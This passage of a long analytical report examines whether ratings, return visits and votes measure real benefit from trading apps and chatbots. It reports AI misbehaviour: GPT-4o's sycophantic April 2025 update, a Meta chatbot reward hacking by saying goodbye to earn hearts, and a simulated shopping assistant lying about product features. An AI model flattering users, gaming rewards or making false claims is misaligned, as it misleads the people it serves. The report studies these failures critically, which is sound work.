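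Competition may not drive out this kind of advice. Schoar has argued that when many customers know little about finance, good advisers struggle to compete with those who exaggerate. Customers could then choose the wrong adviser, much as participants in the investment experiment described earlier preferred the cheerful AI to the cautious one. An AI adviser that earns no commission would not have that incentive to sell expensive funds, but if a company trained it to keep clients happy, it too might not challenge their mistakes.

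### When more trading costs more

In a trading app, engagement can harm the user. Unlike a Spanish learner, who has to practise to improve, an investor can do well by buying a diversified fund and leaving it alone for decades. Trades usually cost money even when the broker charges no commission, because buyers pay slightly more for a share than sellers receive. If each $1,000 trade costs $2, a person with $10,000 who makes 100 trades in a year pays $200, or 2% of her savings, whichever shares she chooses.

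Barber, Huang and colleagues found in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* that users of Robinhood, an American trading app, were more likely than other small investors to trade shares that were attracting a lot of attention. When the app went down, trading fell most in those shares, which supports the idea that its users had been responsible for much of the activity. The researchers attribute the users' preference for these shares partly to inexperience and partly to the app's features.

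Barber and colleagues report that the top stocks Robinhood users bought each day had average returns 4.7 percentage points below the researchers' benchmark over the 20 days after heavy buying. Prices fell by about 9% after the most extreme episodes, according to UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market*. Other investors noticed the pattern and made money by betting that these shares would fall. A measure of engagement would have recorded many people opening the app and trading on the days when users crowded into a share.

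These figures describe only the most heavily bought shares, and some buyers would have sold before the fall, so the average Robinhood user didn't necessarily lose 4.7% in a month. Robinhood could also have benefited people who would otherwise never have invested.

The Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's investment regulator, tested app features in a 2022 experiment. GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca's *Gamification and other behavioural techniques* describes how 2,430 people received $10,000 in play money to trade shares in a simulated app. Some got points for buying or selling, and they made 39% more trades than the control group even though the points had almost no economic value. For the investor with $2 in costs per trade, the same increase would raise her annual costs from $200 to $278.

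Another group saw a list of the most-traded shares and was 14% more likely to trade those shares, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC publishes gamification research and launches new trading simulation tool*. This resembles the crowding on Robinhood, but here random assignment shows that the list caused the extra trading. Participants risked none of their own money, so people with real savings might respond less to points and lists, though they might also respond more because a real app can send reminders for years.

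Game-like features don't always make people trade more. In the Ontario Securities Commission's follow-up experiment, *Gamification Revisited* (2024), people who saw a leaderboard made 2.5 fewer trades than the control group. The commission later examined whether similar techniques could help investors. Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* reports that more than 4,000 Canadians built imaginary $10,000 portfolios from eight shares, and that some techniques modestly improved how well they spread their money. Spreading money widely reduces the damage if one company fails, although eight shares are far fewer than a typical index fund holds.

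In *Gamification Revisited*, the Ontario Securities Commission encourages trading platforms to run A/B tests that measure effects on users, including diversification and very frequent trading. Brokers are unusually well placed to do this because they already hold the data. A broker can calculate how diversified a customer's portfolio is on the day she buys a share and later compare her returns after costs with those of an index fund. A broker testing which version of its app produces more trades could use the same experiment to measure which version leaves customers with more money.

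## Ratings and return visits in live chatbots

A company that runs a general chatbot rarely learns what happened to users after they closed the app, but it does have enormous numbers of ratings and return visits. Several companies have described the results of training chatbots on such data or using it to choose between versions. Anthropic has also compared users' ratings with signs that those users had been harmed.

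### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

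In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept it in check.

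An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal, and the two signals' weights add up to 100%. Training discourages flattery if the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight and encourages it if the thumbs signal has more. Several modest changes could together push training past that threshold even if none would do so alone.

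OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, since many failures are obvious to the user, such as a reply in the wrong language. But a model can avoid a thumbs-down by agreeing with a mistaken user who would dislike being corrected, as well as by fixing its own mistakes.

Before the launch, the updated model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve users. In A/B tests, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and launched the update because users had responded well.

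Users were also more likely to return to the update, according to a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the share of users who came back each day or week had by then become an important measure at the company. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of HH, the version that OpenAI launched and then withdrew, and were more likely to return to it daily.

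The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the *New York Times* that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In both accounts, a few people who had talked to the model at length noticed a problem that the ratings and return visits had not shown.

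The A/B test didn't detect the flattery that users complained about as soon as HH reached everyone. Flattery can be pleasant at first and become irritating with repetition, so the test may have ended before people got tired of it. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many of the others may have kept liking HH. If so, the test measured their preferences correctly.

One user asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. This is obvious flattery. If HH had overpraised only plausible business plans, far fewer people would have noticed, and OpenAI might have kept it.

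Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, partly to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of these people died. The cases show how serious the consequences may be, but not how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. Few of these crises can have resulted from HH itself, which was available for only a few days.

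### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These changes make it harder for a model to launch on good ratings alone.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave having done what they came to do. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI had also changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness instead of only whether people liked an answer at the time.

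OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because ChatGPT is useful. Giving less weight to time spent reduces the incentive to pad answers, but it would not have stopped the company from choosing HH, which did well on return visits. One of the statement's examples is a user who wants to understand her lab results. She might return after every blood test because the explanations are clear and calming, whether or not they are right.

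In the August statement, OpenAI also promised to change how ChatGPT handles personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons instead of telling her what to do. Another change was a reminder to take a break during long sessions. Both changes could reduce some kinds of engagement, which is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept less of it.

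OpenAI soon came under pressure to make its chatbot warmer. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Warmth and safety may be compatible, but the number of daily users doesn't show whether a change has achieved both.

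Much of what OpenAI reported in 2026 was still about use. Six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company blog post. People may be finding more ways to benefit from it, but if the figures cover only those still using it after six months, some of the increase could come from light users dropping out. The figures also don't show how much weight OpenAI now gives thumbs ratings in training.

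The mix of requests has also changed. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Advice is often harder to check than a draft email, so ratings may be less informative than they were in 2024, though the shift in requests doesn't prove this.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

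OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs signal contributed. Han, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three versions of the company's chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can leave on a response.

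Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of responses. The researchers collected a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a small model to predict which responses would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety. The company randomly assigned real users to one of three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

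| | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

*Changes are relative to the version with no weight on hearts.*

Training the model to earn hearts increased the number it received, but also made it say goodbye too readily. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the high weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, and even the version with the low weight answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

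The gain was small in absolute terms. Hearts appeared on 0.1% of responses, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million responses. The model also used "bye" about 21,000 more times per million responses. Most users never left a heart, so the results show little about what they thought of the change.

Han and colleagues describe the method as raising hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness and a drop in safety scores. They preferred the low-weight version, which lost much less helpfulness. But the helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The researchers did not measure whether either version left users better or worse off.

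They chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. When the share of responses a user hearted on her first day was 10 percentage points higher, her odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so this correlation doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts will bring anyone back.

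Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart-predicting model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta later saw among real users. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. A company could therefore predict accurately how much users would like a new version without knowing whether its answers were correct.

Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, and the responses became more cheerful. A warm tone may be part of what people want there. If someone only wants a pleasant chat, a heart could be reasonable evidence that she got one, even though the trials of sycophantic AI found no lasting improvement in well-being. A heart would be much weaker evidence that a chatbot had correctly answered her question about a mole.

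The versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many questions at the ends of their responses. Many of the missing questions were probably empty offers of further help, and some users will have been glad not to see them. But a model that learns to avoid questions might also fail to ask whether a headache came on suddenly.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Training Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions made it end conversations, whereas Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained them to keep conversations going. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot draft four responses to each message. A second model then picked the one it predicted would be most engaging. That model was trained on users' behavior, so no paid raters were needed.

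The researchers tested three definitions of an engaging response. The first required that the user kept talking, the second that she didn't press the button for a different response, and the third both. Over 30 days, they compared versions of a chatbot that selected responses using each definition with the same chatbot without selection.

| A response counted as engaging if the user | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
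|---|---|---|
| Kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Didn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

*Changes relative to the chatbot without selection. The margins of error for returning users are about 4.5 percentage points.*

All three versions improved both measures, but if Chai had chosen the one with the longest conversations, it would have picked the one that brought back the fewest users. A user may keep talking because she is enjoying herself, or because the chatbot misunderstood her and she has to explain again. Asking for another response is a clearer sign that something was wrong.

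According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, which led to a more than 30% rise in retention. In the 30-day experiment, however, the version with the 30.3% rise in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The paper also has the placeholder X where some numbers should be, so its smaller results deserve some caution.

Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot responds, regardless of what it says. When the researchers added a one-second delay to each response, conversations became about 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them about 6% shorter. A company could therefore credit better advice for longer conversations that were actually caused by a faster server.

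Chai's star ratings were less informative than they might seem. The app asks users to rate 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings are four stars, the maximum. Choosing responses likely to get at least three stars made conversations about 10% longer, but choosing those likely to get four had no detectable effect on length. The researchers conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding the best-rated ones. This fits OpenAI's observation that a thumbs-down is usually informative.

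None of these experiments measured whether users were happier, less lonely or otherwise better off. Irvine and colleagues argue that social chatbots exist to engage and entertain, so engagement is itself the goal. That is a fair argument for someone who wants an hour of fiction, although people can stay longer than they later wish they had. It is weaker for a chatbot that plays a mentor, because a user may act on its advice.

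*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not measure what the researchers want to know. It uses the average time spent per visiting user instead, on the assumption that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. But time spent is also a measure of engagement, so it comes no closer than retention to measuring benefit.

### Votes between two answers

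Visitors to public arenas, such as the Arena website, vote for one of two anonymous answers, so they can't favour a famous company. They also asked the question themselves, so they know better than an outside judge what they wanted from the answer.

To find out what wins votes, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on models that can search the web. They used a standard method for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s. They then added features of the answers, such as length. In simplified form, the log of the odds that model A's answer beats model B's is

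s_A − s_B + βd

where d is a scaled difference between the two answers in the feature. If β is above zero, answers with more of that feature tend to win, even after allowing for how strong the models are.

Longer answers tended to win (β = 0.33), as did answers with more citations (β = 0.21). A language model then checked, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Citations that supported the claim had a β of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

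Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. This makes sense if most of them saw that a claim had a source but didn't open it. A company that trains on these votes would reward its model for adding links, whether or not they supported the model's claims.

The evidence is only correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. They didn't test whether adding irrelevant citations to an answer would win it more votes. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough, and voters may have liked them for that.

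Votes did reflect some real differences in quality. When the researchers entered a model without web access against models that could search, it won 90 comparisons and lost 126, with 99 ties. The difference was clearest on factual questions. The researchers also compared the same model with and without web access in the general arena, where people don't expect a model to search. Voters had no overall preference, but they favoured the version with web access on factual questions. Citations were hidden, so links can't explain that result. Miroyan and colleagues attribute it to the version's precise dates, names and statistics. Voters could see those details, but checking whether they were correct would have taken more effort.

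Length also mattered less for factual questions, where its β was 0.16. The rating model above would predict this if people rely less on style when they can judge the content. But it may also be that people don't want long answers to short factual questions. Factual questions made up only 19.3% of those in the arena, and many of the rest were requests for analysis, recommendations or guidance.

The researchers also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The votes were clearly not random, but the two groups could also agree because they share a taste for long answers with many links.

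### How people rate conversations that may have harmed them

Arena votes record which answer people prefer before they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of what happened afterwards. They focused on conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead to actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

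The researchers used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In an example from Anthropic's summary, a user with common symptoms fears that she has a rare disease. The risk of false beliefs is rated "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms her self-diagnosis without caveats.

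On 350 test ratings, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The test used only 50 conversations, so the classifier is better suited to finding broad patterns than to giving precise rates.

Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs were rare, at about 1 in 1,300. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

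At such low rates, these cases would hardly change an average rating even if users rated them perfectly. If 1 in 1,300 conversations did severe harm and users gave every one of them a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues classified another 563,612 conversations, which users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, by their potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these conversations overall, and to a higher percentage of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

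The pattern changed when conversations showed signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and then felt that these did not reflect their values. Some had sent such messages to romantic interests or relatives and wrote afterwards that they regretted it instantly. Ratings were also well below average when users appeared to have adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. Some of these users believed in elaborate conspiracies, and some had ended relationships as a result. Most still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to think Claude had misled them.

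One reading is that users give lower ratings to harmful responses once they can see the harm. This fits the results well, since a person can see that a message has started a fight, but someone with a false belief thinks it is true.

But part of this result is built into the method, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who writes that she regrets sending a message and then clicks thumbs-down has expressed the same opinion twice. The study therefore shows that people who voice regret also tend to give low ratings, but not what share of the people who were harmed ever noticed.

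Many users who notice a problem with a response won't return to the same conversation to report it. A user might give a thumbs-up to a message Claude wrote for her, send it, and lose a friend over it the next day, but her rating would still count in Claude's favour.

The result for value judgements is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues couldn't find any clear examples to test the value-judgement classifier on, and it detected no cases in the main sample of 1.5 million conversations.

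Some of the higher ratings for conversations that were only potentially harmful may reflect direct, useful advice. In one of the researchers' invented examples, a user hasn't eaten, has a report due and asks the AI to "just decide" for her. One response tells her to stop and eat something at once. Another gives much the same advice but reminds her that she knows her situation best. The researchers classify the first as supporting a loss of autonomy, but a hungry person with a deadline might reasonably prefer it.

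Timing could also explain some of the difference. Thumbs-up rates rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and potentially harmful conversations became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared those conversations with the average for the whole period. If all the potentially harmful conversations had taken place between June and October 2025, their expected thumbs-up rate would be about 83%, 3 points above the overall average, even if users were indifferent to the risk.

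The same problem affects another of their findings. In months when a larger share of rated conversations was about mental health, more of those conversations were potentially harmful (a correlation of 0.92). This could mean that such conversations attract users, but any two figures that both rise over a year will be correlated.

The people who leave ratings are not typical users either. They may be more likely to respond when a conversation was unusually good or bad, and the mix of conversations they rate can change. For example, as models make fewer obvious programming mistakes, fewer people may bother to report them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. But the researchers found the same pattern within each subject, so differences between programming and personal conversations probably don't explain the main result.

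Training on human preferences doesn't have to reproduce any bias in these ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer so that developers can use its scores in training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, then used the model's scores to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't noticeably change the share of responses that took over the user's judgement, although raw thumbs ratings might suggest an increase.

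## Ways to test whether a measure reflects benefit

Anthropic could compare ratings with signs of harm only because some users wrote about what happened next. Most users don't, so a company needs other evidence to tell whether its ratings or return visits reflect benefit.

### Comparing past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can check a proxy using the tests in which it measured both the proxy and, months later, the outcome it cares about. If the changes that raised the proxy also tended to improve the outcome, the proxy is probably a fair guide to similar changes in the future.

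Suppose a company makes a Spanish-learning app and a health chatbot, and runs six A/B tests on each. After three months, it gives the app's learners an independent Spanish test and finds out how many of the chatbot's users with a medical problem got suitable care. The figures below are invented, and the changes in return visits are the same for both products to make the products easier to compare.

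| Test | Return visits (percentage points) | Drills: Spanish score (points) | Advice: users who got suitable care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| B | +2 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| C | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| E | −2 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| F | −3 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

Across the six tests, the correlation between return visits and the later outcome is 0.97 for drills and zero for advice. Launching the three changes that raised return visits would improve Spanish scores by an average of 1.7 points but would not, on average, improve the care that chatbot users get. Six tests are too few to be sure, though. The 95% confidence interval for the advice correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.8.

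Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, had 307 tests of a large recommendation system to work with. They judge a proxy by the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome, which is

ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test, and the noise is the variance that chance adds within one test.

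The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose a noisy proxy has a ρ of 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 3, while a steadier one has a ρ of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25. The steadier proxy scores higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.40. With 100 times as many users, the noise almost vanishes and the noisy proxy scores 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the steadier one.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried three measures that experts at the company thought relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. The measures scored 0.26, 0.17 and 0.03, and the best weighted mixture of them scored 0.30. The past tests thus revealed that the third measure was almost useless, even though the experts had thought it relevant.

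Chance can also make a useless proxy look good. If one group in a test happens to contain more keen users, both its early visits and its later results will be higher, even if the change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that, for many of their measures, noise in the measure had a correlation of about 0.6 with noise in the long-term outcome. Their method estimates and removes this noise, unlike a simple comparison such as the one in the table.

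### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the later outcome. A language-learning company could use records of past learners to predict test scores at six months from behaviour in the first week. Suppose the formula adds 3 points for each day of practice and 0.2 points for each percentage point of accuracy. If a new version raises practice by half a day and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, the predicted gain is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 points, and the company has this estimate after a week instead of six months.

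*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this. The company must assign versions at random, and the relation between early behaviour and later outcomes must be the same for new users as for past ones. The early measures must also capture all of the new version's effect on later outcomes, which is Prentice's requirement for surrogates in medicine. The last condition is hard to meet in the case of the mole, because bad reassurance can delay a diagnosis without changing anything the user does in the first week.

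The index has worked fairly well for business decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked it on 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that it agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time. That figure is less impressive given that always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. Of the changes the index would have launched, 79% were also winners at two months, but it missed 35% of the winners. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

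But these studies show only that early engagement can predict later engagement or revenue. To validate a proxy for benefit, a company has to measure benefit as the final outcome. Duolingo, for example, could give independent language tests to learners in a sample of its experiments.

### When early and late effects differ

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about short experiments. The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but the exceptions included changes to the quality of content, which matters most for advice.

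Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months. Users seem to have needed months to react to quality they could see for themselves. They would presumably take longer to react to bad medical advice, if they noticed it at all.

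Goodhart's law also limits this method, because a proxy that passed every past test can still fail once a company starts to optimise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. If the platform sends everyone a notification on day seven, engagement that day will rise without the product getting any better, so there is no reason to expect a rise on day 60. Past tests are an equally poor guide to a version trained to please raters if none of those tests included such a version.

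Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a proxy. Few platforms have enough of these experiments to build a good index from them alone.

### Ratings after the consequences

A company could also ask users to rate an answer once they know how things turned out. If a user asked about a mole, for example, the company would ask for the rating after the user has seen a doctor. But many people will ignore a question about a conversation they had three months ago, and developers can't wait three months between rounds of training.

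In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences of following a chatbot's advice. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer on which of three products to buy, if any. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer can't. A language model plays the customer and rates the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product meets the customer's requirement. Those ratings guide the training.

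When training used ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' actual gains fell. The chatbot learned, for instance, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in both ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
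| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Gain from the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*Ratings are from 1 to 5. The gain is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Regret is based on whether buyers returned the product.*

The two chatbots would have scored about equally well in an A/B test that used immediate ratings, even though one of them left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

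Even in hindsight, users may lack the information to judge whether they benefited. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they never found out whether they had missed a suitable product. Similarly, a user whom a chatbot persuades not to see a doctor may not learn what the doctor would have said.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes needn't be accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate, provided that the chatbot's claims can't influence those outcomes. Suppose 1 in 100 moles like the user's is a melanoma. A simulator based only on this rate could show raters one late diagnosis for every 100 reassurances, and training would then discourage the chatbot from reassuring everyone. But the simulator couldn't teach the chatbot which mole was the melanoma. The researchers had a full list of the products' features in the shopping experiment, but an equivalent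 list for moles would require biopsies.

Waiting also helps less when luck dominates the outcome. Suppose one adviser's portfolios earn 1 percentage point a year more than another's on average, and the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. If returns are normally distributed and independent from year to year, the better adviser has only a 54% chance of being ahead after one year and a 67% chance after 20. Averaging over thousands of clients doesn't help much, because clients with the same shares gain and lose together. Clients who rate their advisers after a year would mostly be rating the market, much as people trusted the imaginary robo-advisers more when told of a gain. For investments, a company would do better to score the advice on fees and diversification, which it can observe the day the advice is given.

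### Marks from doctors

Doctors can mark medical answers without waiting for an outcome. The best-known large set of such marks is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese successor, reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

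A hypothetical rubric for the mole might give 5 points for telling the user to have a doctor examine it, give 3 for asking whether it has changed, and subtract 6 for calling it harmless based on a photo. An answer that tells her to see a doctor but asks nothing scores 5 out of 8, or 63%. Her satisfaction doesn't count, so reassuring her doesn't raise the chatbot's score.

Written criteria seem to make automatic marking much more reliable. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a grader that used criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language model that judged answers as a whole. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that in five of HealthBench's seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors at least as well as the average doctor did.

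However, average scores can hide dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

The criteria can also be flawed. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with clinicians. Some criteria award full points for doing "at least one of" several things, and others require all of them. When they split these criteria into separate items and graded the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 percentage points in the "at least one" cases and 18.9 in the "all" cases. The ranking of six models did not change, so the scores are safer for comparing models than for judging how good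 any one of them is. Long answers can also sway an automatic grader, so the benchmark adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Models now do very well by this standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on HealthBench Professional, even when the doctors had unlimited time and could search the web.

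A good answer doesn't always lead to a good decision, though. Doctors grade the chatbot's reply based on what the user told it, but they don't see whether the user left out a symptom, understood the reply, could afford the appointment or went to it. In the British experiment with medical scenarios, most of the models' knowledge was missing from participants' final answers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites an argument by Alaa and colleagues that medical benchmarks often fail when researchers check them against real clinical data.

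Developers have also begun to train models on such criteria, as *Health-SCORE* does. This rewards a model for writing whatever the grader counts, so a developer who trains on one set of criteria needs a separate set to test the result. Criteria are also less useful for choices with no single right answer, such as those about pensions.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Researchers have compared doctors' ratings with what happened to patients at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a tool that runs GPT-4o in the background of a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Patients don't see its signals, which are green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that interrupts the clinician.

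*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits in which Penda randomly gave an AI tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

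Patients' reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant. About 60% of patients didn't say whether they felt better.

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet fewer than 5% of patients who answered said they weren't feeling better. Many of the errors may not have mattered within eight days, since most infections clear up anyway. The doctors may also have been strict or inconsistent, since pairs who read the same notes agreed about errors only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Because the doctors judged written notes, a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could have raised their ratings more than it improved care.

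OpenAI funded that study, and several of its authors worked there or at Penda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at the same clinics. Most of its authors worked at neither organisation. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, a more demanding main outcome than the earlier study's.

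| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
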